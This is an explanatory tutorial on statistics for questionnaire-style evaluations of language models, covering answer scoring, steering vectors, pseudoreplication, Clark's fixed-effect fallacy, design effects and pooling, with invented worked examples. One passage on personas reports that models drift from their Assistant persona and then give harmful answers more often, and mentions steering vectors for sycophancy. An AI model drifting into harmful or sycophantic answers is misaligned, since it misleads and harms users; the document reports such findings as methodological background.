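# Statistical methods for detecting small effects in survey-style evaluations of language models

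## Survey-style evaluations and small effects

In a survey-style evaluation, researchers give a language model questionnaire statements, or questions without a correct answer, and turn its answers into numbers. Most tests of language models have an answer key, so a score of 80% is meaningful by itself. A questionnaire has no key, because agreeing with "I make friends easily" is neither right nor wrong. Researchers therefore mostly measure whether the answers change when they alter the model's instructions, the character it plays or the numbers inside it. The change is often small, in which case the conclusion depends on the statistical analysis.

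The results of survey-style evaluations can have practical consequences. Developers have models rate their own sentiment in welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) point out that such ratings can inform decisions about safety or welfare only if they measure the state they are supposed to measure. Social scientists use models as stand-ins for human respondents. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) checked this practice against real American survey data in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*.

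### From statement to score

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used a fairly typical set-up. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a questionnaire of fifty statements (often called "items") on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Each prompt named a fictional character for the model to play and asked how far it agreed with a statement, with five allowed answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For "I feel little concern for others", the model answered "disagree" as Tony Soprano and "strongly agree" as Logan Roy, the patriarch in the series *Succession*. The researcher then converts each answer to a number from 1 to 5, reversing the scale for statements like this one, where agreement indicates less of the trait (here agreeableness).

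That number is a sampled rating, the most familiar kind of answer score. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so asking again may produce a different answer. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three statements happened to appear twice with identical prompts, and only 70.5% of the 139 usable pairs of answers from various models matched exactly.

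Researchers who can see the token probabilities can use them directly instead of sampling an answer. To get the probability of agreeing, they add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean agreement and divide by the total probability of all permitted answers. Martorell and Bianchi did something similar with a numeric scale. They asked models to rate, for example, their happiness from 0 to 9, and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. If a model puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, its score is 7.4, whereas a sampled rating would be 7 or 8.

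The logit difference goes back one step further. Before a model computes probabilities it computes a logit for each token, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, put statements to a model under the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" and scored each answer as

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-),$$

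where $y^+$ is the answer that fits the behaviour under study ("Yes" for some statements, "No" for others) and $y^-$ is the opposite answer. With only two permitted answers, the probability of $y^+$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. A logit difference of 0 therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.50, a difference of 2 to 0.88 and a difference of 4 to 0.98. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses the margin between the log-probabilities of two answers, which for single tokens is the same quantity.

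There is no standard for choosing among these methods, and the choice can change the results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer from a model, using 32 million simulated answers from ten models to questions from four political surveys. For votes in the 2017 German election, forcing the model to pick from a list of valid options gave agreement with real voters that was 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than reading the probabilities of the first token. The study measured how closely the answers resembled those of human respondents, not how sensitive each method was to small shifts. Still, results from studies that score answers differently may not be comparable.

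### Steering vectors and personas

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to these activations to change the model's behaviour. Braun computed such vectors from pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer. One pair offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and one copy ends with the impatient choice while the other ends with the patient one. Braun recorded the activations $a$ at one layer for both copies and averaged the difference over $N = 250$ pairs:

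$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

During the test, the software replaces each activation $a$ at that layer with $a + \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is the steering coefficient. A coefficient of zero leaves the model unsteered, and a negative one steers it away from the behaviour. Braun tried seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 on fresh prompts and fitted a straight line to the average scores. The slope of that line, the change in answer score per unit of coefficient, measured how well the vector worked. Researchers like the method because it takes little compute and requires no retraining. They can also use it to test cause and effect. If adding a "happiness" direction raises a model's happiness ratings, the model presumably uses something along that direction when it produces them.

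A persona is a character or identity that a model adopts because someone told, trained or steered it to. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the default persona, a helpful Assistant that developers instil after the initial training on text. The researchers replaced it using system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and wrote five for each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They also found that models drift away from the Assistant without being told to, especially when users are emotionally vulnerable or press the models about their own nature, and that models far from the Assistant gave harmful answers more often. This is one reason to ask whether a persona shifts answers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, which developers could use to detect changes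 in a model's character during training or use. Social scientists also need to know whether personas shift answers, because a simulated respondent is useless if the description of the person doesn't affect its answers. The description usually does have some effect. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) reports earlier findings that personas explain a sizeable share of the variance in models' survey answers, though they have little effect when models label other people's texts.

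### Standard errors, p-values and false positives

Suppose a researcher puts one statement to a model 100 times and the ratings average 3.40, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a single answer from the average. Another 100 answers would have a slightly different average, and the standard error estimates how much the average would vary from one batch to the next. For $n$ answers with standard deviation $s$,

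$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05.$$

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which is seldom true of questionnaire data as a whole. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, here from 3.30 to 3.50. Over many repeated experiments, about 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true value.

Now the researcher adds a steering vector and collects 100 more answers, which average 3.50 with the same spread. The difference is 0.10 and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.071$. The p-value is 0.16, which is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the vector had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the vector has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this difference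 is not significant. The confidence interval for the difference, which runs from −0.04 to 0.24, is more informative because it shows that the data are compatible with no effect and also with an effect twice the size of the one observed.

A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. At a threshold of 0.05, someone who tests twenty vectors that have no effect should expect about one false positive. That rate holds only if the standard error is correct. If the standard error is too small, false positives become more common, and readers can't detect the problem from the p-value alone.

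Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies tend to draw error bars of one standard error, which readers take as nearly certain to contain the true value, though they do so only about 68% of the time. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that with fewer than a few hundred data points, intervals based on the theorem are usually much too narrow.

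### What counts as small

Some effects are large enough to detect with simple statistics. When Martorell and Bianchi steered eight models along directions for four states, such as happiness and boredom, the ratings moved by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average on a scale from 0 to 9. A shift of 0.1 points on a five-point scale is harder to detect than its size relative to the scale suggests, because scores also differ between statements. The same model may strongly agree with one statement and disagree with the next, a three-point gap unrelated to steering. Replacing four statements in a questionnaire of forty with ones that score a point higher raises the overall average by 0.1, as much as the effect in question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger unseen population. On that view, the choice of these forty statements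 is itself a source of random variation.

Effects also vary from one statement to another. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared answers with and without a persona on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, and found that answers to most questions hardly changed while answers to a few changed a great deal. Braun studied Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model whose effect sizes may not carry over to current ones, and started from earlier findings that the same steering vector helps on some prompts, does nothing on others and backfires on the rest. So a small average effect can come from slight shifts on every statement or from large shifts that nearly cancel.

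### How often evaluation papers test for significance

Arawjo also remarks that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers that introduce new benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers went through those by hand and kept 445.

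Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of papers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare scores. A paper with error bars but no test would count, so the share that tested significance is at most 16% and probably lower. Later in the paper, they shorten the description to "any statistical testing", and the shorter version has spread. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that 16% of papers report "any statistics", while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) keeps the original wording.

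The number is also less precise than its decimal place implies, because two people who coded the same sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately across all the review's questions (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out company reports, and it includes steering and persona studies only if they introduced a benchmark. Some steering and persona studies do much better than the average benchmark paper. For example, Martorell and Bianchi report confidence intervals and correct for the number of tests they ran.

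Later papers suggest that researchers still omit confidence intervals and significance tests. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that were published without either, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) criticizes benchmark reporting in general for the same omission. As *EvalSafetyGap* rightly adds, this doesn't mean that every published difference is noise. A gap of forty percentage points between two models is usually convincing without a p-value, but a shift of a tenth of a point on a questionnaire is not.

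### An example data set

The following data are invented. A researcher has a steering vector that is supposed to make a model more agreeable, and gives the model 40 statements to rate at each of the seven steering coefficients that Braun used. Each combination of statement and coefficient is a cell, and the researcher samples 20 ratings per cell. A higher rating always means a more agreeable answer.

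| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Statements | 40 |
| Rating scale | 1 to 5 |
| Steering coefficients | −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Answers per cell | 20 |
| Answers in total | 40 × 7 × 20 = 5,600 |
| Observed average slope | 0.03 points per unit of coefficient |
| Standard deviation of slopes between statements | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of average levels between statements | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of answers to the same prompt | 0.5 |

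In symbols, the $k$-th answer to statement $i$ at coefficient $x_j$ is

$$y_{ijk} = a_i + b_i x_j + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the statement's average level, $b_i$ its slope and $e_{ijk}$ the scatter among answers to one prompt. The equation treats ratings as continuous, which is an approximation because they are whole numbers from 1 to 5. The true slopes $b_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.10, and slopes estimated from the answers vary more because of the scatter.

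Going from one end of the grid to the other, a distance of 3 units, raises the average answer by 0.09 points. That is about 2% of the length of the scale and less than a tenth of the standard deviation between statements. The slopes vary by more than three times their average, so the answers to many statements probably move the wrong way. But 5,600 answers is a lot of data, and the average slope is positive. Does the vector shift the model's answers?

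## Which observations are independent

Whether 5,600 answers are a lot of data depends on how many of them are independent. In the example data set, one answer to a statement predicts the other 139 fairly well, because answers to the same prompt vary by about 0.5 points while the statements' averages vary by a full point. There are only 40 statements, and the standard error can be very different depending on whether the sample size is taken to be 40 or 5,600.

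### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call choosing the wrong count pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) illustrates it with maple leaves rotting on a lake bottom. An ecologist wants to know whether leaves decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres, and places eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. After a month the two groups of bags differ significantly. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it isn't evidence about depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and eight bags in one place can't show how much spots vary. Hurlbert treats the spots as the experimental units and the bags as only measuring instruments, so the ecologist should have spread the bags over several spots at each depth.

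Pseudoreplication is therefore testing for an effect "with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered", where the error term is the test's estimate of chance variation. Because the definition depends on the hypothesis, the same eight bags are adequate for a question about one spot but not for one about a depth. Hurlbert checked 176 ecological experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

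In a survey-style evaluation, twenty answers to "I make friends easily" measure the model's response to that statement precisely, but they contain no information about its response to "I start conversations". At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, the twenty answers would be nearly identical and nobody would count them as twenty observations. A higher temperature adds no statements, and it often makes the answers vary only a little more. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models for yes-or-no verdicts on pieces of code, forum comments and meals, ten times per prompt. When no earlier conversation preceded the prompt, the repeated answers were 96.9% consistent on average.

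Paraphrases, translations and reversed option orders are also versions of one statement. They help because they average out quirks of presentation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same answer slot up to 91.67% of the time. The experimenters removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 arrangements of the prompt. But a statement in English and Russian, with both option orders, is still one statement measured four ways. If the steering vector happens to work well on one version, it will probably work well on all four. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models a Russian translation of every scenario and kept the scenario as their unit of analysis. They also cite a fitted model in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

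Answers can also influence one another directly. If a researcher presents all the statements in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. Temkit placed 5 to 50 earlier exchanges before an item, with answers that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split, and this moved the probability of a given verdict by about five percentage points on average. That is large compared with an effect of 2% of the scale. Using a fresh context for every answer avoids this problem, and the example data set assumes fresh contexts throughout.

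### A thousand answers from one model

Answers from one model all come from the same network with the same training, so they don't differ in the way that people do. Some researchers still treat them as if they came from different people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants. Lin accepts that answers from fresh contexts may be independent draws from that model's distribution of outputs.

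When a researcher surveys 1,000 people, the formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ estimates how much the average would change with another 1,000 people, but when one model gives all 1,000 answers, it estimates how much the average would change if the same model answered again. The second quantity is usually of little interest, and researchers can make it as small as their budget allows by collecting more answers. The difference matters when researchers use models to simulate a crowd. When many people guess a quantity, their errors partly cancel, so the average guess is often good. Researchers who tried to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" with simulated people failed, according to Lin, because the simulated people's errors were not independent.

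Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates three levels that such analyses confuse. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher sampled or manipulated independently, which may be a model, a prompt or a session depending on the design. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. If a researcher runs each of several models 20 times and averages the runs, each model has 20 observations but contributes only one data point to a comparison between models. Lin would treat a comparison of fewer than five models as essentially descriptive, and suggests generalizing over independent items from a defined population instead. This advice suits the example data set, which has one model and 40 statements.

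Counting overlapping samples as independent observations can make p-values far too small. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, though it concerns activations rather than survey answers. The researchers fine-tuned four models on helpful, harmless or mixed examples and compared the shape of the resulting activations. From each set of 250 activation points, they drew 64 random subsets of 160. Two such subsets share about 102 points on average, so the 64 subsets are largely the same data. Treating them as independent observations drove the p-values far below 0.05. The researchers call those p-values exploratory and average the 64 subsets into a single observation before drawing conclusions.

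Temkit tested in two ways whether a conversation's prevailing answer has a different influence when it matches an item's correct verdict than when it contradicts it. Counting every observation as independent gave a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 20.9. Averaging within each item first, which leaves 63 pairs, gave 3.9. The effect was large enough to remain statistically significant, but many of the shifts that steering researchers look for would lose significance if their t-statistics fell fivefold.

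### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had this argument about words before ecologists had it about lakes. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized the standard analysis of experiments in which people respond to words. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers test a limited number of words but draw conclusions about a whole class of words, such as verbs.
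2. Words differ in ways that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Another selection of words would have given a somewhat different result, just as another group of people would have.
3. The standard test allows for the chance selection of people but not for the chance selection of words. In statistical terms it treats people as a random effect, meaning a sample from a population, and words as a fixed effect, meaning the complete set of interest.
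4. A significant result therefore supports a conclusion about how other people would respond to these same words. To extend it to other words is the fallacy.

Clark's remedy was to compute the test statistic twice, once with people as the sample ($F_1$) and once with words ($F_2$), and to combine the two:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation expected by chance, so larger values are stronger evidence. The combined F is always smaller than both the F by people and the F by words. If both are 6, the combined F is 3. In an example from Schuurman's lecture slides (2011), an effect was significant by people and marginally significant by words, but its combined p-value was 0.195. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments without a true effect. In extreme cases, either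 test alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which means at least half the time at a threshold of 0.05. The combined test was too cautious when the words hardly varied.

The premises also apply to questionnaires, with statements in place of words. But a study of a single steered model has a worse problem than the experiments Clark criticized, which at least included real variation between people. With one model, repeated answers replace the people, so if the researcher also treats the statements as fixed, the only remaining source of error is the random choice of tokens.

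### Statements that are fixed by design

There are two good objections to applying Clark's argument everywhere. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with \`the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, argue that researchers can control the variability of items by matching them across conditions or by rotating them through all conditions, and then need no separate analysis by item. The example data set is perfectly matched, because every statement appears at every steering coefficient. A statement with a high average level raises the scores at −1.5 and 1.5 equally and does not affect the slope. But matching removes only differences in level. If steering moves some statements up and others down, a different set of 40 statements would still have a different average slope.

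The other objection is that the second premise may not matter. A researcher may only want to know whether scores on one particular questionnaire changed. The 40 statements are then the whole population, so their selection adds no error. This is legitimate if the claim is only that scores on these 40 statements changed on average. A claim about statements of this kind in general needs a different standard error, one that includes the error from selecting these 40.

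The example data set shows how different. The squares of the seven coefficients add up to 7, so with 20 answers at each coefficient, the estimated slope of one statement has a variance of $0.5^2/(20 \times 7) = 0.0018$ from the scatter of the answers alone. If the statements are fixed, this scatter is the only source of error in the average of 40 slopes:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0018}{40}} = 0.007.$$

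If the statements stand for a larger population, the variance of the true slopes, $0.10^2 = 0.0100$, comes on top:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{sampled}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0100 + 0.0018}{40}} = 0.017.$$

| Claim | What would change in a repetition | Standard error of the slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 40 statements moved on average | The answers | 0.007 | 0.017 to 0.043 |
| Statements of this kind move | The answers and the statements | 0.017 | −0.005 to 0.065 |

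(The second interval extends 2.02 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, because the variation between statements is estimated from only 40 of them.) The observed slope of 0.03 is thus clear evidence that the vector moved these 40 statements, on average, but weak evidence that it moves statements of this kind, with a p-value of about 0.09. Collecting more answers to the same statements would not strengthen the weak evidence much. With 1,000 answers per cell instead of 20, the standard error for the fixed statements would fall to 0.001, but the one for sampled statements would stay at 0.016.

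Temkit's experiment produced a similar result for forum comments. A test that treated each observation as independent found an effect of conversation history with a p-value below $10^{-7}$. But the study had only 21 comments, and Temkit then recalculated the effect many times from random samples of whole comments to include the uncertainty from the choice of comments. The resulting 95% interval for the standardized effect ran from −0.23 to 0.01, which just includes zero.

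### A personality inventory and 40 generated statements

If repeating a study with different statements would count as replicating its finding, then the claim relies on the statements being a sample, however the paper's methods section describes them.

Frising and Balcells gave Llama 3.3 the fifty statements of a standard Big Five inventory. There is a decent case for treating such an inventory as fixed, because its designers chose the statements deliberately rather than at random, other laboratories use the same ones, and the score is defined as the average over exactly these statements. For the claim "scores on this inventory rose", the smaller standard error, which treats the statements as fixed, is right.

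Researchers usually go further, though, and say that the vector made the model more agreeable, a trait that other inventories measure with different sentences. The result may not carry over to those inventories, because the wording of well-known inventories appears in language models' training data. Lin reports that models' coherent answers to familiar questionnaires can become incoherent when the phrasing is unfamiliar. For a claim about agreeableness, the statements are therefore a sample, and a small one if fifty statements cover five traits. Because the sample isn't random, even the larger standard error is only an approximation and may well be too small.

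Now suppose the researcher asked a model to write 40 statements that an agreeable person would agree with. Treating these statements as fixed is hard to defend, because running the prompt again would produce a different list and nobody is interested in these 40 in particular. The population they represent is also narrower than it seems, since it is only what that model writes in response to that prompt. The list may also include paraphrases, such as "I enjoy helping others" and "I like to help people". The researcher should merge or remove such pairs before counting, because otherwise the count will overstate the number of independent statements.

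### Whether to aggregate by statement every time

Much of the advice on evaluations is given without regard to what the researcher is claiming. Didenko and colleagues write that researchers in several fields agree on analysing data at the level of the item. They cite Hurlbert, the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and Miller, who recommends computing standard errors from the average score on each question. Under this rule, the researcher would reduce the example data set to one slope per statement and analyse the 40 slopes.

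The same review cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues, whose position doesn't quite fit the consensus. Didenko and colleagues summarize it as saying that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatments, and that correlation within groups is not enough by itself. (A clustered standard error allows answers to the same statement to depend on one another.) In the example data set, the answers to a statement are obviously correlated, but the researcher applied every coefficient to every statement, so treatment assignment gives no reason to cluster. The remaining reason would be that the statements are a sample from a larger population, and whether to treat them as one again depends on the claim.

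If the researcher had instead steered the model on 20 statements and left it unsteered on the other 20, the treatment would vary between statements, and clustering would be necessary even for a claim about these 40 statements only. The standard error of the difference would be at least $1.0 \times \sqrt{1/20 + 1/20} = 0.32$ points, more than three times the 0.09-point shift across the whole grid.

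Abadie and colleagues give the better account of what a claim requires. Aggregating by statement is still a good default, because most researchers want to generalize and few specify how far. It is also simple, and Lin notes that when groups are of equal size, as when every statement has the same number of answers, analysing the averages is mathematically equivalent to fitting a more complex multilevel model. But for a claim about one fixed questionnaire, aggregation gives an interval that is too wide. In the example, the standard error is 0.017 instead of 0.007. Lin therefore chooses between aggregation and other methods based on the target of the inference.

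Neither approach works well with very few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. Forty statements are slightly under that threshold. They also warn that for panels of 11 to 20 models, tests at the 5% level produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

### The design effect

Kish's design effect measures how much correlation within statements inflates the variance of an average. Suppose there are $k$ statements with $m$ answers each. Every answer has variance $\sigma^2$, two answers to the same statement have correlation $r$, and answers to different statements are independent. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For the $m$ answers to one statement, there are $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, so

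$$\text{Var}(\text{sum for one statement}) = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\left[1 + r(m-1)\right].$$

The overall average adds $k$ such sums and divides by $km$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\left[1 + r(m-1)\right].$$

The fraction is the variance for $km$ independent answers, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would yield the same precision.

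Temkit estimated a correlation of 0.066 within items, which looks small enough to ignore. With the 140 answers per statement of the example data set, however, the design effect is

$$1 + 0.066 \times 139 = 10.2.$$

The 5,600 answers would carry as much information as about 550 independent ones, and the correct standard error would be 3.2 times the naive one. Temkit made the same adjustment, which reduced its 8,387 observations on 63 items (about 133 per item) to an effective sample size of roughly 870.

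Temkit also found a correlation of 0.026 within models but based the adjustment on the items because their correlation was larger. Each of the twelve models contributed about 700 observations on average, so the same formula gives a design effect of about 19 for models. For a claim about language models in general, the smaller correlation reduces the effective sample size more because the groups are bigger.

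The figure of 0.066 does not apply to raw ratings, which are far more strongly correlated. Temkit's observations are shifts from a baseline, with ten answers averaged in each condition, and the subtraction removes the differences in level between items. In the example data set, differences between statements account for $1.0^2/(1.0^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.8$ of the variance in raw ratings at a given coefficient, ignoring the tiny contribution of the slopes. A correlation of 0.8 gives a design effect of 112 and an effective sample size of 50. More answers per statement would not raise the effective sample size, because it approaches $k/r$, which is also 50, as $m$ grows.

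All of this applies to an average level, such as the model's mean agreeableness over the 40 statements, but not to a contrast made within each statement, such as the difference between steered and unsteered answers. Each statement's level cancels when a researcher subtracts one of its averages from another, so multiplying the standard error of the slope by $\sqrt{112}$ would make it far too large. If statements differ only in level, the correlation reduces the variance of such a difference to $1 - r$ times what the formula for independent answers gives, or a fifth of it in the example.

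Differences between the statements' slopes do not cancel, and they raised the standard error from 0.007 to 0.017. The correlation between raw ratings does not indicate how large these differences are, but Temkit's correlation does because it is calculated from shifts. The design effect is therefore a reasonable adjustment for the average shift in that study.

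## Pooling answers across statements

Pooling means combining the answers to different statements into one number or one test. Researchers who give a model a questionnaire usually do this without comment, but even a precisely estimated average can be a poor summary of the individual answers.

The main reason to pool answers across statements is power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. In the example data set, the slope of a single statement has a standard error of about 0.04 from the scatter of the answers alone, which is too large to distinguish a slope of 0.03 from zero. The average slope over all 40 statements has a standard error of at most 0.017. Pooling also helps because each statement has peculiarities of wording, and their effects partly cancel over many statements. Sometimes the average is also what the researcher wants to know, as when a developer asks whether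 a vector makes a model more agreeable overall, even if the answers to some statements don't change.

The trouble is that very different changes, and sometimes no change in the trait at all, can produce the same pooled result.

### Differences between statements

Researchers who use models to simulate particular people often pool all the questions when they compare predicted answers with real ones. Much of the agreement they find may be unrelated to the person. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and hardly anyone agrees with another, a model that predicts the average answer to each will look accurate for anybody.

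To see how much of the accuracy comes from this, one can split the answer of person $p$ to statement $i$ into four parts:

$$z_{pi} = \mu_i + u_p + v_{pi} + e_{pi}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the statement's mean over all people, and $u_p$ is the person's tendency to answer higher or lower than others on all statements. The person-by-statement part, $v_{pi}$, is a further stable difference specific to this person and this statement, such as an unusual fondness for jazz. The noise, $e_{pi}$, changes from one occasion to the next. Separating $v_{pi}$ from $e_{pi}$ requires people to answer the same statement twice, because only $v_{pi}$ stays the same.

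In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) applied this split to four public data sets in which language models had predicted real people's answers. For three of them, they scored predictions released by the original researchers, and for SocSci210 they ran the released model themselves. They subtracted each question's human mean from both the answers and the predictions, and calculated how much of the remaining variance the model explained. They also compared the model's accuracy with that of a simple rule that predicts each participant's answer as the mean of the other participants' answers.

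| Data set | Participants | Questions | Variance explained after removing question means | Accuracy of the model (0–100) | Accuracy of the question mean (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 1,728 | 133 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 2,057 | 49 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES (2016 election survey) | 4,256 | 4 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | 55,751 | 556 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

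(The counts are for the column on variance explained. Accuracy is comparable within a row but not between rows.)

The simple rule performed best in all four data sets. The models' predictions depended somewhat on the descriptions of people. When Ahn and colleagues assigned each Megastudy participant the predictions made for someone else, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero. But longer descriptions helped only modestly. Demographic details alone explained 2.2% of the variance, and a participant's full record of earlier surveys explained 4.4%.

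Inconsistent answers explain only part of the model's failure to predict people's deviations from the mean, because most of what it missed was stable. Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, which makes it possible to separate noise from stable differences. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance in deviations, each person's general tendency 6.4%, and the person-by-statement part 54.8%. The participants' earlier answers, which the model did not have, recovered 58% of the person-by-statement part, whereas the model recovered about 10%.

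Researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they remove the question means. Toubia and colleagues, who created the Twin-2K-500 simulations, measured their overall accuracy relative to how well people reproduce their own answers, and the simulations did well. Peng and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each question, which removes the question means, and found that the same simulations distinguished people poorly. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the first test, the simulations reached 89.0% of human consistency, but predicting each question's mean for everyone reached 92.6%.

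The same split works for steering, with coefficients in place of people. In the example data set, nearly all of the variance in the answers comes from differences in level between statements and from scatter. Differences between the slopes account for 0.8%, and the average slope, the effect the researcher cares about, for 0.07%. If the researcher correlates the 40 statement averages at a coefficient of −1.5 with those at 1.5, and levels and slopes are unrelated, the correlation will be about 0.94. It is high mainly because some statements get more agreement than others at any coefficient, so it doesn't show that the model's personality hardly responds to steering. Subtracting each statement's average over all coefficients before computing the correlation removes these differences in level.

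### Unequal numbers of answers

Differences in level can also look like an effect of steering. The example data set avoids this because every statement has 20 answers at every coefficient. In practice, models refuse some questions or produce text that can't be scored, and steering changes how often they do. In an experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), more than 88% of answers were valid at coefficients up to 2.0 but fewer than 68% at 4.0. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) calculated their rates from coherent answers only, and for one model they accepted steering strengths at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent at some layers.

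Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate two statements 100 times each, with and without steering. The unsteered model usually refuses to say whether it trusts strangers, and the steered model answers more often.

| | Unsteered: valid answers | Unsteered: mean | Steered: valid answers | Steered: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I try to be polite" | 90 | 4.5 | 90 | 4.7 |
| "I trust strangers" | 30 | 2.0 | 90 | 2.2 |
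| All answers pooled | 120 | 3.88 | 180 | 3.45 |
| Average of the two statement means | | 3.25 | | 3.45 |

Steering raises the mean rating of each statement by 0.2 points, yet the pooled mean falls by about 0.4, because the steered answers include many more ratings of the lower-rated statement. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an effect found within every group reverses when the groups are combined. With thousands of answers, the reversed effect would be highly significant.

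Averaging within each statement and then across statements gives the right answer here, but it would not if the unsteered model rated its trust in strangers only when the rating was going to be low. The 30 valid answers would then be a biased sample, and no weighting could correct that. Researchers should therefore report the number of valid answers per statement and condition. If they have access to token probabilities, they can avoid most of the problem by scoring those instead of sampled text.

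### Opposite movements and influential statements

Even with complete data, different sets of rating changes can have the same average of 0.1 points, as in the following invented examples.

| Statement | Vector A | Vector B | Vector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I enjoy helping others" | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| "I forgive people easily" | +0.1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| "I avoid arguments" | +0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "I trust what people tell me" | +0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
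| Average change | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average size of change, ignoring the sign | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Only vector A makes the model slightly more agreeable in the ordinary sense. Vector B affects only helpfulness. Vector C has by far the strongest effect, but it makes the model both warmer and more quarrelsome, so "a small increase in agreeableness" would describe it poorly.

A significant average doesn't exclude vector B's pattern. Suppose $k$ of $n$ statements move by the same amount, the rest don't move, and the researcher has measured every change precisely. The average change divided by its standard error across statements is then

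$$t = \sqrt{\frac{k(n-1)}{n-k}}.$$

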